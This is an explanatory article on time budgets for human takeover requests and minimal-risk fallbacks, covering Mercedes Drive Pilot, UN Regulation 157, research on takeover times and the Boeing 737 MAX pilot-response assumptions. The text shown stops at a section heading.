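# Takeover time budgets and minimal-risk fallback when human help arrives late

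## The problem of an unanswered request for help

An automated system that works alone most of the time will occasionally meet a situation it cannot handle. Usually it signals for help, and a person takes control or makes the decision. But people sometimes answer late or not at all, and the system has to do something in the meantime. The problem is easiest to see in cars, but engineers and lawmakers have also met it in trains, chemical plants, government offices and, more recently, software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

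Suppose a driver on a German motorway has switched on Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives by itself in dense traffic, and has started a film on the central display. Heavy rain begins to interfere with the sensors, so the car issues a takeover request, a signal asking the driver to take control. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), the status display pulses red and a visual warning interrupts the film, accompanied by a sound or vibration.

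If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car keeps driving and still brakes or steers to avoid sudden obstacles. After a certain time the request expires, and the car slows to a controlled stop with its hazard lamps on. It keeps prompting the driver to resume while it slows, and the driver can still take over. Once stopped, the car secures itself against rolling, places an emergency call to the manufacturer's response center and unlocks the doors so that helpers can get in.

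Mercedes-Benz wrote that description while it was still testing the system. The German authorities approved Drive Pilot in December 2021 under UN Regulation 157, the international rule on automated lane keeping (Mercedes-Benz, 2021). S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its comparable system and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from this year's revised models, partly because of high cost and weak demand. According to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the newest S-Class reached the United States without it. The sequence of events in the car is still the clearest model of the problem because every step is visible and it ends quickly.

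A driver might not answer a takeover request because of a medical emergency, which is the example Mercedes-Benz gives. The driver might also be asleep, have missed the signal, have taken it for a false alarm, or be looking at the road but still working out what is going on. Some of these drivers will answer in another two seconds and some never will. An interior camera can narrow down the possibilities, but silence looks much the same in each case, and the car needs a rule that works for all of them.

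### The sequence and its arithmetic

Take away the motorway and four steps remain, which recur wherever a machine or a program depends on a human who may not be there:

1. The system recognizes a difficulty that it will not be able to handle. The lead time is how long before the difficulty this happens.
2. It sends a request.
3. It waits. The designers may have fixed the length of the wait beforehand, or the software may calculate it for the occasion. This wait is the time budget, and it ends at the moment when the system stops relying on an answer.
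4. Either usable help arrives within the budget or the system falls back, meaning that it takes some action by itself.

A system can still let the human take over after the time budget runs out. In the Drive Pilot design, the driver can take over while the car is stopping, but after the timeout the car no longer depends on the driver doing so.

These steps have to fit into the time available. If the system waits for the whole of its budget and nobody answers, it must still have time to carry out the fallback before the difficulty arrives. So:

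lead time ≥ time budget + time the fallback needs

or, with a letter for each quantity, L ≥ B + F.

Some invented numbers help. A car's diagnostic software finds that a failing power supply will last another 20 seconds, and a gentle stop takes 8. The car can then wait at most 12 seconds for its driver. With a budget of 15 seconds, an unanswered request would leave the car still rolling when the power went. (When the difficulty is a place, such as a closed lane, the sum errs a little on the cautious side, because a braking car covers less ground each second and so delays its own arrival.)

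The condition B ≤ L − F limits the time budget to what is left of the lead time after subtracting the time needed for the fallback. Designers cannot set the budget solely by how long people would like to have. They have to check whether a person can respond within it, by comparing it with the takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the human's first deliberate control input. If the budget is 3 seconds and most drivers need longer, the car satisfies the inequality, but the request is close to useless because the fallback will usually begin before the driver has reacted.

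If L is smaller than F, even a fallback that starts at once will finish too late, and waiting for a human delays it further. For this reason, Mercedes-Benz states that Drive Pilot does not rely on the person in the driver's seat to manage an urgent hazard. Takeover requests are for problems the system can detect in advance. In an urgent hazard, the system brakes or swerves by itself, though the company concedes that a deer running out directly in front of the car might be impossible to avoid.

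A driver who touches the wheel one second before the timeout has answered in time but still needs time to steer around the hazard. The time reserved after the budget must therefore be long enough for the automatic stop if nobody answers, and for the driver's maneuver if the driver answers late. If the maneuver takes longer than the automatic stop, reserving only enough time for the stop is insufficient.

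Research on automated driving uses slightly different terms, which can cause confusion. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, uses "time budget" for the whole interval from the request to the point where the system reaches its limit. It splits this interval into the predicted takeover time and a "takeover buffer", extra time that designers add to allow for prediction errors and to take pressure off the driver. The time budget is nearly the lead time in the inequality above, and equals it if the car sends the request as soon as it recognizes the difficulty. A "10-second time budget" in a driving study therefore usually describes how far away the trouble was, and does not necessarily mean that the car waited 10 seconds before beginning to stop.

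When the inequality does not hold, there are a few ways to satisfy it. Better sensors or maps lengthen the lead time. A quicker fallback leaves more of that time for waiting, though harder braking has drawbacks. The system can also start slowing down as soon as it sends the request. Liang and colleagues include such deceleration in their outline of a takeover. When the problem is at a fixed place, slowing down gives the human more time and also shortens the eventual stop. Asking much earlier is less attractive because a driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm.

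### Who has to respond

Not every car that steers itself hands over in this way. The common vocabulary comes from SAE International (2021), an engineering society whose document J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The levels that matter for unanswered requests are 2, 3 and 4, and they differ in who must respond when the system reaches its limit:

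- At Level 2 the human driver must respond, with or without a signal, because the driver is supervising the system all along.
- At Level 3 the human must respond when the system requests it, and until then may attend to something else.
- At Level 4 the system must respond by itself and bring the vehicle to a safe stop, with no human needed.

Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system. The levels describe the roles that the design assigns, not how well anyone performs them. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control but is still the driver. By the same reasoning, a person asleep in a Level 3 car is still the one who is supposed to answer a request to take over.

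Drivers of Level 2 cars may also fail to respond. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule for such driver assistance, requires the car to warn a driver who seems disengaged and to come to a complete stop if the driver does not respond to the warnings. Unlike a Level 3 takeover request, which hands the driver a task the system was doing, these warnings remind the driver of a task that was already theirs.

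A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society examines whether a Level 3 car that stops by itself thereby becomes a Level 4 car. J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The essay argues that if this means whatever state the system can reach, then any system that reliably stops, even in the middle of a traffic lane, counts as Level 4, and Level 3 disappears as a category.

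The essay's remedy is to distinguish the condition a system can attain from the condition one should expect, given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle. A car with a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic may be unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in its lane is the best anyone could expect. A car that loses its sensors after hitting a deer may also have to stop in its lane, because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But this stop falls short of the expected condition, because an intact automated system could have reached the shoulder. On this reading, the expected condition is the same at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 4 the system must reach it, while at Level 3 the human is supposed to, and the car on its own does only what it can.

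This seems right to me as an account of the levels, but it sits awkwardly with the word "fallback".

The distinction also explains why "fallback" has different meanings. In J3016, the fallback at Level 3 is the human's task, and the automatic stop when the human doesn't respond is called a "failure mitigation strategy". Engineers outside the car industry don't divide the task this way, so they use "fallback" for whatever the system does by itself when no usable help has come.

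### Safe states

A fallback needs a safe state, which is a condition that a machine or program can hold without a human while the hazard does not grow. A car in a parking bay with the brake on and the engine off is in a safe state and can stand there for a week. A nuclear reactor reaches one after a trip, the automatic shutdown in which control rods stop the chain reaction. The fuel goes on producing heat for a long time afterwards, so the state is safe only as long as cooling continues, but equipment can supply that without decisions from an operator. A paused program is usually in a safe state too, since it keeps its data and changes nothing until somebody resumes it.

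An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait safely for help. Without engine power it descends, and circling uses up fuel, so each minute of waiting leaves fewer options. Its nearest safe state is on a runway. An automatic fallback therefore has to be able to fly the approach and land, or at least keep flying until somebody else can land the aircraft.

Once a system is in a safe state, its request for help no longer has a deadline, and it can repeat the request every minute or wait until morning. The fallback time, which is the time needed to reach that state, may be only seconds for a car at 60 km/h. For an aircraft over an ocean, it includes the flight to the nearest usable runway, which may take hours.

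Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. Volvo Cars' *Emergency stop assist* describes a driver-assistance function that stops the car in its lane with the hazard lights on when the driver is unresponsive. A driver who recovers should then move the car somewhere safe. Until then, the car is in the path of traffic coming from behind. Similarly, if a program pauses after taking money out of one account and before paying it into another, the money is missing for as long as the pause lasts.

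### What happens at the timeout

The timeout default is what the system does when the time budget ends without an answer. There are four basic possibilities, all familiar from daily life.

| Default | What the system does | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Ends the activity and goes to a safe state | A clothes iron beeps after lying still for some minutes and switches off if nobody moves it |
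| Hold | Leaves things as they are and keeps the request open | A courier finds nobody at home, leaves a card and keeps the parcel at the depot |
| Refuse | Treats silence as a no and closes the request | A bank texts a customer to confirm an unusual payment, gets no reply and declines it |
| Proceed | Treats silence as a yes | A computer announces a restart for updates and restarts when the countdown runs out |

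Stopping is the natural default for something already in motion, as when an industrial plant trips. Refusing makes sense only when the request was for permission to do something new. Holding also prevents the new action, but it keeps the request open so that a late answer can still take effect. A parcel held at a depot can still be delivered when the recipient replies late, whereas a customer who confirms a payment after it has been refused may have to start again at the till.

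The defaults also fail in different ways. Proceeding does harm when the person who didn't answer would have said no, and refusing does harm when they would have said yes. Holding is harmless only if the current state is safe, so a courier can hold a parcel for a week, but an aircraft cannot circle for that long. Stopping can also be dangerous, which is why the Volvo driver should move the car afterwards.

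Systems often combine several defaults in sequence. The courier holds the parcel for a week and then sends it back. Drive Pilot keeps driving during the wait and stops afterward if no answer has come, so its designers had to decide what the car does while an answer may still come and what it does if none comes in time. Designers of a software agent that waits for a user's approval face the same two decisions but can make them differently. For instance, the agent can pause only the action that needs approval and continue the rest of the task.

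## How long people take to respond

The same driver can have different takeover times in different laboratories because researchers differ on what counts as the driver's first deliberate control input. Many measure until the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. Others measure only until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues note that the international standard, ISO 21959, defines takeover time as ending when manual driving starts, and that researchers interpret this to mean either point.

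On either reading, the driver may not yet understand the traffic. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the steps separately with 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. Some drove manually and some supervised the automation. The rest let the car drive at up to 120 km/h while they read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. For the Tetris players, who were the most distracted, 90% had reached each step by these times:

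| Step after the request | Time by which 90% had done it |
| --- | --- |
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First looks at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

A driver can thus control the car for several seconds before checking what is behind it. Mirror glances are only a rough sign of awareness, and some of the delay also occurs in ordinary driving, since the manual drivers did not look in the mirror immediately either. Kuehn and colleagues estimate the extra delay for distracted drivers at up to 5 seconds. About 90% of the drivers who had been supervising the automation had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds.

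In a study by Kuehn and colleagues, a simulated car stopped by itself if the driver had not taken over after 10 seconds, which is also the central waiting time in UN Regulation 157. This happened in some cases. The researchers concluded that a takeover period must be longer than 8 seconds for at least 90% of drivers to react correctly, and that some drivers need more than 10.

Drivers reach stable control some time after their first input, and the delay depends on the maneuver. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared gaps of 3 to 6 seconds between the driver's first input and reaching the obstacle. Four seconds was the shortest gap that kept collisions within the experimenters' limit.

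### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and reports 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The standard deviation was 1.45 seconds. In their review, Liang and colleagues call the 520 values "takeover cases", but each one is an average over a group of people, so the 1.45 seconds measures how much the conditions differed from each other. Individual drivers vary more than that, so the figure does not show that nearly everybody responds within 6 seconds.

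Zhang and colleagues analyzed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. This isolates the effect of one factor because everything else stays the same, but few experiments test any given factor. Second, they correlated 18 factors with takeover time across all the conditions, which uses far more data but can mix up the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Third, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects of several factors at once and allows each study its own baseline.

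The table gives the change in mean takeover time according to the paired comparisons and the model. The model's baseline is 2.15 seconds, for an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car with an audible request, no traffic nearby and a driver looking at something not in their hands.

| Factor | Paired comparisons | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time available, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
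| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41 s (against visual only) | −0.51 s |
| Request includes a vibration | −1.41 s (against visual only) | −0.35 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

The estimates agree in direction, which is good evidence that the effects are real, but the sizes of the effects are less certain. The paired comparisons for sound, vibration and traffic are each based on five or fewer studies, and the two estimates for handheld devices differ by more than half a second.

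Handheld devices slow people down partly because drivers have to move their arms back to the controls. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that this movement took longer than noticing and processing the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. Drivers can easily miss a purely visual request when they are looking at something else. Once a request includes sound or vibration, further refinements seem to do little to speed up the response. For example, signals that pointed toward the hazard did not shorten the mean takeover time, though they might still improve what the driver does next.

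Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly out of caution, or by getting less absorbed in other activities. Across studies, older groups had somewhat longer takeover times (a correlation of 0.22), but they also took part in different kinds of experiments.

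### Why the spread grows with the mean

Across the 397 conditions that reported both figures, mean takeover time correlated with the standard deviation among drivers at 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to make takeover times vary more, with the slowest drivers falling further behind the average. If holding a phone raises the mean by 1.3 seconds, adding 1.3 seconds to the time budget will probably not be enough for the same share of drivers to take over in time.

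Two experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite show how much more response times can vary when the mean is longer. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Drivers who had a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A budget of twice the mean would be 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in the stop-sign experiment but only 2.1 in the countdown experiment, so even a margin proportional to the mean would have covered fewer of the slow drivers who had the countdown.

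The distribution also has a long tail of slow responses, so the standard deviation does not fully describe the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extremely rare responses, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Most early experiments put drivers in urgent situations, but many real handovers would be routine, such as when the car approaches its motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) therefore tested 26 drivers with no hazard ahead. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to take control. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, a report on the study in the engineering magazine Eureka.

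Drivers took longer to respond, and their response times varied more, when they had a secondary task. The slowest response took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, in a group where nobody was over 52 and nobody faced an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should accommodate the whole range of response times rather than work from the mean or median.

A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over when there is no urgency may be able to respond much faster in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency by distinguishing the ability to take over from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat. Relaxed handovers therefore take longer than an urgent takeover has to, and drivers on an ordinary trip will want more time than emergency response times suggest.

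Experiments listed by Liang and colleagues suggest that when drivers are given more time, their slower responses use up only part of it. In one, raising the available time from 5 to 7 seconds lengthened the mean takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. In another, raising it from 3 to 15 seconds added only about one second. In both cases, drivers still had most of the extra time left after their first input.

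Drivers woken from sleep can take minutes to respond. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a simulator representing a Level 4 car, and timed how long they took to switch off the automation after an alarm. Over 33 drives without time pressure, the average was 1.5 minutes and the maximum about 3.5 minutes. The group was very small, and the drivers again had no reason to hurry.

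Results under time pressure are less extreme. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking passengers in automated cars, summarizes experiments by Wörle and colleagues in which sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds. Sixty seconds appeared to be enough for a takeover, but people given only 15 seconds drove significantly worse. *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, which reports a simulator experiment with 31 drivers, puts the transition from sleep to full wakefulness at up to 30 minutes. A person could therefore meet a one-minute deadline and still drive poorly for some time afterward.

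### Too little time and too much

In a review published in a journal in 2026 (preprint 2025), Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcome as an upside-down U. By time budget, they mean the whole interval up to the system's limit. When it is too short, drivers brake or swerve too hard, and some crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, level off, and then decline if the budget becomes needlessly long.

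The evidence is much stronger for the rising part of the curve. Past the peak, the curve is thought to fall because an early request may look like a false alarm and a slow handover is inefficient and can annoy the driver. But in their review, Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and they say safety stays high beyond the peak. If safety were the only measure, the curve might flatten instead. One of the studies they cite found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The upside-down U is a sketch that fits the general pattern of results, and they propose experiments to measure it.

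The tabulated studies recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers' takeover time averages 2.65 seconds, and the budgets exceed it by an average of 6 seconds. Most of a recommended budget is therefore takeover buffer, the time left after the driver's first input.

Takeover times vary so much that a fixed budget will be too short for some people and longer than necessary for others. An adaptive budget would be the takeover time predicted for the particular driver and situation, plus a buffer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, ran an experiment to find out how large this buffer should be.

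In one simulator study, 57 drivers travelled on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Each driver took over from the car nine times, once for each combination of three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. The memory task was to track a blue box and press a button when it returned to an earlier position. The car always issued its takeover request 7 seconds before it would have reached a collision ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get around it. The researchers recorded the closest approach to a collision, the hardest braking and the sharpest steering. Afterward, drivers rated their satisfaction and the risk they had felt, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

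Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic worsened all six measures. The harder memory task affected only satisfaction, perceived risk and the closest approach. Results were best when drivers had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds.

However, the experimenters did not set the buffer independently of how quickly drivers took over. With a fixed 7 seconds, a driver who took over after 2 seconds had a 5-second buffer, and one who took 5 seconds had a 2-second buffer. Drivers with larger buffers may have done better because they were more skilled or had an easier situation, so it is unclear how much the extra time itself helped.

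Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Their preferred budget, grouped by takeover time, followed a line:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Drivers who took 2 seconds to take over preferred a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and those who took 5 preferred about 10.4. Liang and colleagues derived a simple rule from such preferences: add 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if it is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Awkwardly, the budget drops when the predicted time passes 3 seconds, so a driver at 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 gets only 8.4.

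The rule matched the drivers' stated preferences better than the fixed 7 seconds, with a 13% smaller average error. This is a modest test because the buffers came from the same drivers' answers, and because most of them wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget might also have done better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no driver has yet tried the adaptive version in this research.

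### What volunteers in a simulator know

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they are in an experiment, and they usually know a takeover request is coming. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. In the adaptive-budget experiment, drivers practiced for ten minutes and then received requests at intervals of 30 to 60 seconds. A commuter might go weeks without a request and then get one while busy with an email.

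In the meta-analysis, drivers responded about 1 second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the averages include practiced responses. Studies also left out drivers who never reacted, because they had no takeover time to record. Both practices make the published averages too low as estimates for an unprepared driver.

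An opposing bias is that volunteers may not hurry in a simulator as they would on a road, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Liang and colleagues' review cites an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The drivers and situations also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of simulator effects more than the exact number of seconds, which seems reasonable. A designer can rely on the finding that holding a phone slows people down, but should not copy 2.72 seconds into a specification.

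### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, they relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again 5 seconds later.

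Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and it assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and immediately counter it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). FAA guidance allowed this assumption. The guidance allotted 1 second to recognize an emergency and 3 more to react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. A joint review of the certification found no studies to support those figures.

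Partly on this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Yet Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a response that took more than 10 seconds in one of Boeing's own simulator tests. Certain failures count as catastrophic and require specific safeguards if pilots take at least 10 seconds to counter them.

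The tests were also easier than the real failure because the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognize. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In flight, that sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings.

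On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, which first pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered it with the switches on the control wheel. Later in the flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in 6 minutes, and the crew countered each activation until the last few, when their corrections were too small.

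These pilots responded repeatedly but did not carry out the procedure that would have disconnected the stabilizer motor. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, disconnected the motor after several activations, and landed safely. A measurement that stopped at the first control input would have missed this difference.

The FAA then issued an emergency directive telling pilots to disconnect the motor and leave it disconnected. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, later said the FAA had assumed 99 in 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

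On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The automated system MCAS had pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain began to correct this with the trim switches about 3 seconds after the movement ended, roughly 12 seconds after it began. The crew discussed the cutoff switches for the trim motor and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data indicate that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

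The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which covered other large passenger aircraft as well as the MAX. It said that manufacturers whose safety assessments assume an immediate and correct pilot response should consider every alert the crew might face, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions and write them into its rules, and called for cockpit systems that tell pilots which action to take first when several alerts go off together.

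## From takeover request to standstill under the UN lane-keeping rule

Under UN Regulation 157, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The rule covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The main version now in use, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), came into force on January 4, 2023, and calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and the wait a "transition phase".

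The table shows the earliest times the regulation allows for the maneuver and the stop when a car is traveling at 60 km/h and its driver never responds. The standstill time is calculated from the braking limit.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Alerts the driver, turns off films and other entertainment on its displays, and keeps driving | 5.4.3, 6.1.4, 6.4.1 |
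| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds something the driver can feel | 5.4.3.2, 6.4.1 |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal-risk maneuver and the hazard lamps | 5.4.4.1, 5.5.2 |
| About 14 s | Reaches a standstill after braking at 4 m/s² | 5.5.1, 5.5.2 |
| Afterward | Switches the system off and blocks it until a new engine start | 5.5.4, 5.5.5 |

### While the car waits

Paragraph 5.4.3 requires the system to keep operating while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow the car to keep it safe but may not bring it to a standstill unless the situation requires it, for example because a queue or an obstacle blocks the lane. A manufacturer therefore can't treat the takeover request as the start of the stop. A physical warning that starts below 20 km/h is a small exception, since a jolt of the brakes at that speed can stop the car. If traffic halts the car during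 the wait, it can stay where it is but must turn on its hazard lamps within 5 seconds.

The request begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. Judging by the simulator study by Kuehn and colleagues, most distracted drivers will have looked up by the time the request escalates at 4 seconds, so the escalation matters most for the few who have not.

Turning off the film removes one distraction, but the car can't turn off a phone in the driver's hand, which matters because handheld devices delay takeovers more than hands-free tasks do. The car must also operate the wipers, lights and demister so that a driver who looks up can see out.

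The system also can't withdraw a request. Under paragraph 5.4.4, a request ends only when the driver switches the system off or the minimal-risk maneuver starts. If heavy rain blinds the sensors and clears three seconds later, the driver still has to take over or the car will stop. This can cause an unnecessary stop, but it also keeps the system from canceling a request while the driver is reaching for the wheel.

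None of this delays the response to an imminent collision, for which the car brakes hard or swerves at once.

### Coming to a standstill

During the maneuver, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except for a very short jolt to get the driver's attention or after a severe failure. At 4 m/s², a stop takes 4.2 seconds from 60 km/h and 9 seconds from 130 km/h. With the ten-second wait, the shortest ordinary sequence lasts about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h. Paragraph 5.5.2 sets no minimum braking rate, and braking at 2 m/s² would double the stopping time.

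The car must stop in the place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, which can mean changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder. Normally it may not begin the lane change in the first 3 seconds of the minimal-risk maneuver. It can start sooner if the shoulder is about to end, if a failure leaves less time, or if the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. While changing lanes, it uses its direction indicators instead of its hazard lamps.

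The driver can still take over at any point before the car has stopped. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), which contains the text in force from September 2021, requires the car to show a picture of hands and a steering wheel during the request. When the maneuver starts, the picture must change to show greater urgency, for instance by flashing red.

At a standstill the system switches itself off. The hazard lamps stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver can drive away manually at once, but paragraph 5.5.5 keeps the automation unavailable until the next engine start, which might discourage people from ignoring takeover requests.

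### Severe failures

Paragraph 5.4.4.1.1 allows the car to start the maneuver immediately, with no ten-second wait, after a severe failure. The regulation distinguishes two kinds:

- A severe vehicle failure impairs the automation and would also impair manual driving. The examples are loss of the power supply, failure of the brakes and a sudden loss of tire pressure.
- A severe system failure is a very improbable breakdown of an essential part of the automation, such as an electronic control unit, that affects safe operation.

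The loss of one sensor does not qualify unless something else also makes operation unsafe. After an ordinary failure like this, the car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the fault, but the usual wait then applies.

Without the exception, a car whose power supply was about to fail might have to wait so long that it could no longer stop in time. The exception lets designers shorten the time budget, to zero if necessary.

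Paragraph 5.4.4.1.1 permits but does not require an immediate stop. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger one. After such a failure, the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible. A driver whose brakes have partly failed may therefore get a takeover request when the car has already begun to stop.

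### What counts as taking over

While a request or a minimal-risk maneuver is under way, a driver can end the automation through the controls in three ways, under paragraphs 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2:

- by steering, while holding the wheel, firmly enough to override the system
- by braking or accelerating enough to override it, while holding the wheel
- by taking hold of the wheel in response to the request, if the system confirms that the driver is attentive

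The system also has a dedicated off switch. Its design must guard against accidental presses and make sure the driver has control of the steering, for instance by checking for hands on the wheel.

All of these routes require the driver to have control of the steering, so the legal test differs from the one used in many laboratories. In many experiments, braking hard with both hands off the wheel would count as a takeover, and its time would be recorded. Under the regulation, a driver who does this has slowed the car but has not switched the system off, and the ten seconds continue to run.

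A driver can also take over in the legal sense, by gripping the wheel and looking ahead, without turning the wheel by the 2 degrees that many experiments require to count a takeover.

A driver counts as attentive if they meet any one of three criteria: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving their head mainly toward the driving task. Manufacturers may use other criteria that are equally safe. The test doesn't measure whether the driver has understood what they are looking at. Distracted drivers often don't check the mirrors until several seconds after taking control, so many could meet the legal test before they know what is behind them.

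Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch automatically to a simpler system that continuously steers or controls speed. It may fade out its steering corrections, and emergency braking stays on. The lane-keeping system can delay the handover while it is avoiding an imminent collision, and it can reduce or suppress driver input that would cause one.

### Checking that the driver is available

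The regulation requires the car to check continuously that the driver is available to take over, because a takeover request is of little use if the driver has fallen asleep or moved to the back seat. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

Sleep and illness are harder to detect. Paragraph 6.1.3.1 requires at least two separate signs, within the last 30 seconds, that the driver is available. Its examples are use of a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. If the system can't detect or monitor two signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. The warning continues until the driver responds appropriately. If the driver doesn't, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

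In the slowest case, a driver passes the check and loses consciousness a moment later:

| Stage | Longest or shortest duration | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last signs of availability expire | 30 s at most | 30 s |
| Warning about availability | 15 s at most | 45 s |
| Wait after the takeover request | 10 s at least | 55 s |
| Braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² | 4 s | 59 s |

The car could therefore drive for most of a minute with nobody able to respond. From 130 km/h, the total is 64 seconds. It can be longer if the system waits more than the ten-second minimum or the car brakes more gently. It can also be much shorter, because the system may classify the driver as unavailable at any time and need not wait the full 30 seconds if a camera detects closed eyes.

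In this example, a driver who has only dozed off gets 25 seconds of signals between the first warning and the start of the maneuver. That is longer than the 15 seconds after which people drove significantly worse in experiments by Wörle and colleagues, but well short of the 60 seconds that appeared to be enough. It makes sense to detect sleep before the car needs anything from the driver, because a driver who wakes at the warning then has time to recover before having to drive.

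Being available is a lower standard than being attentive. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat, so they can pass the availability check for the whole journey. This is intentional, because a Level 3 system is meant to let the driver do something else.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

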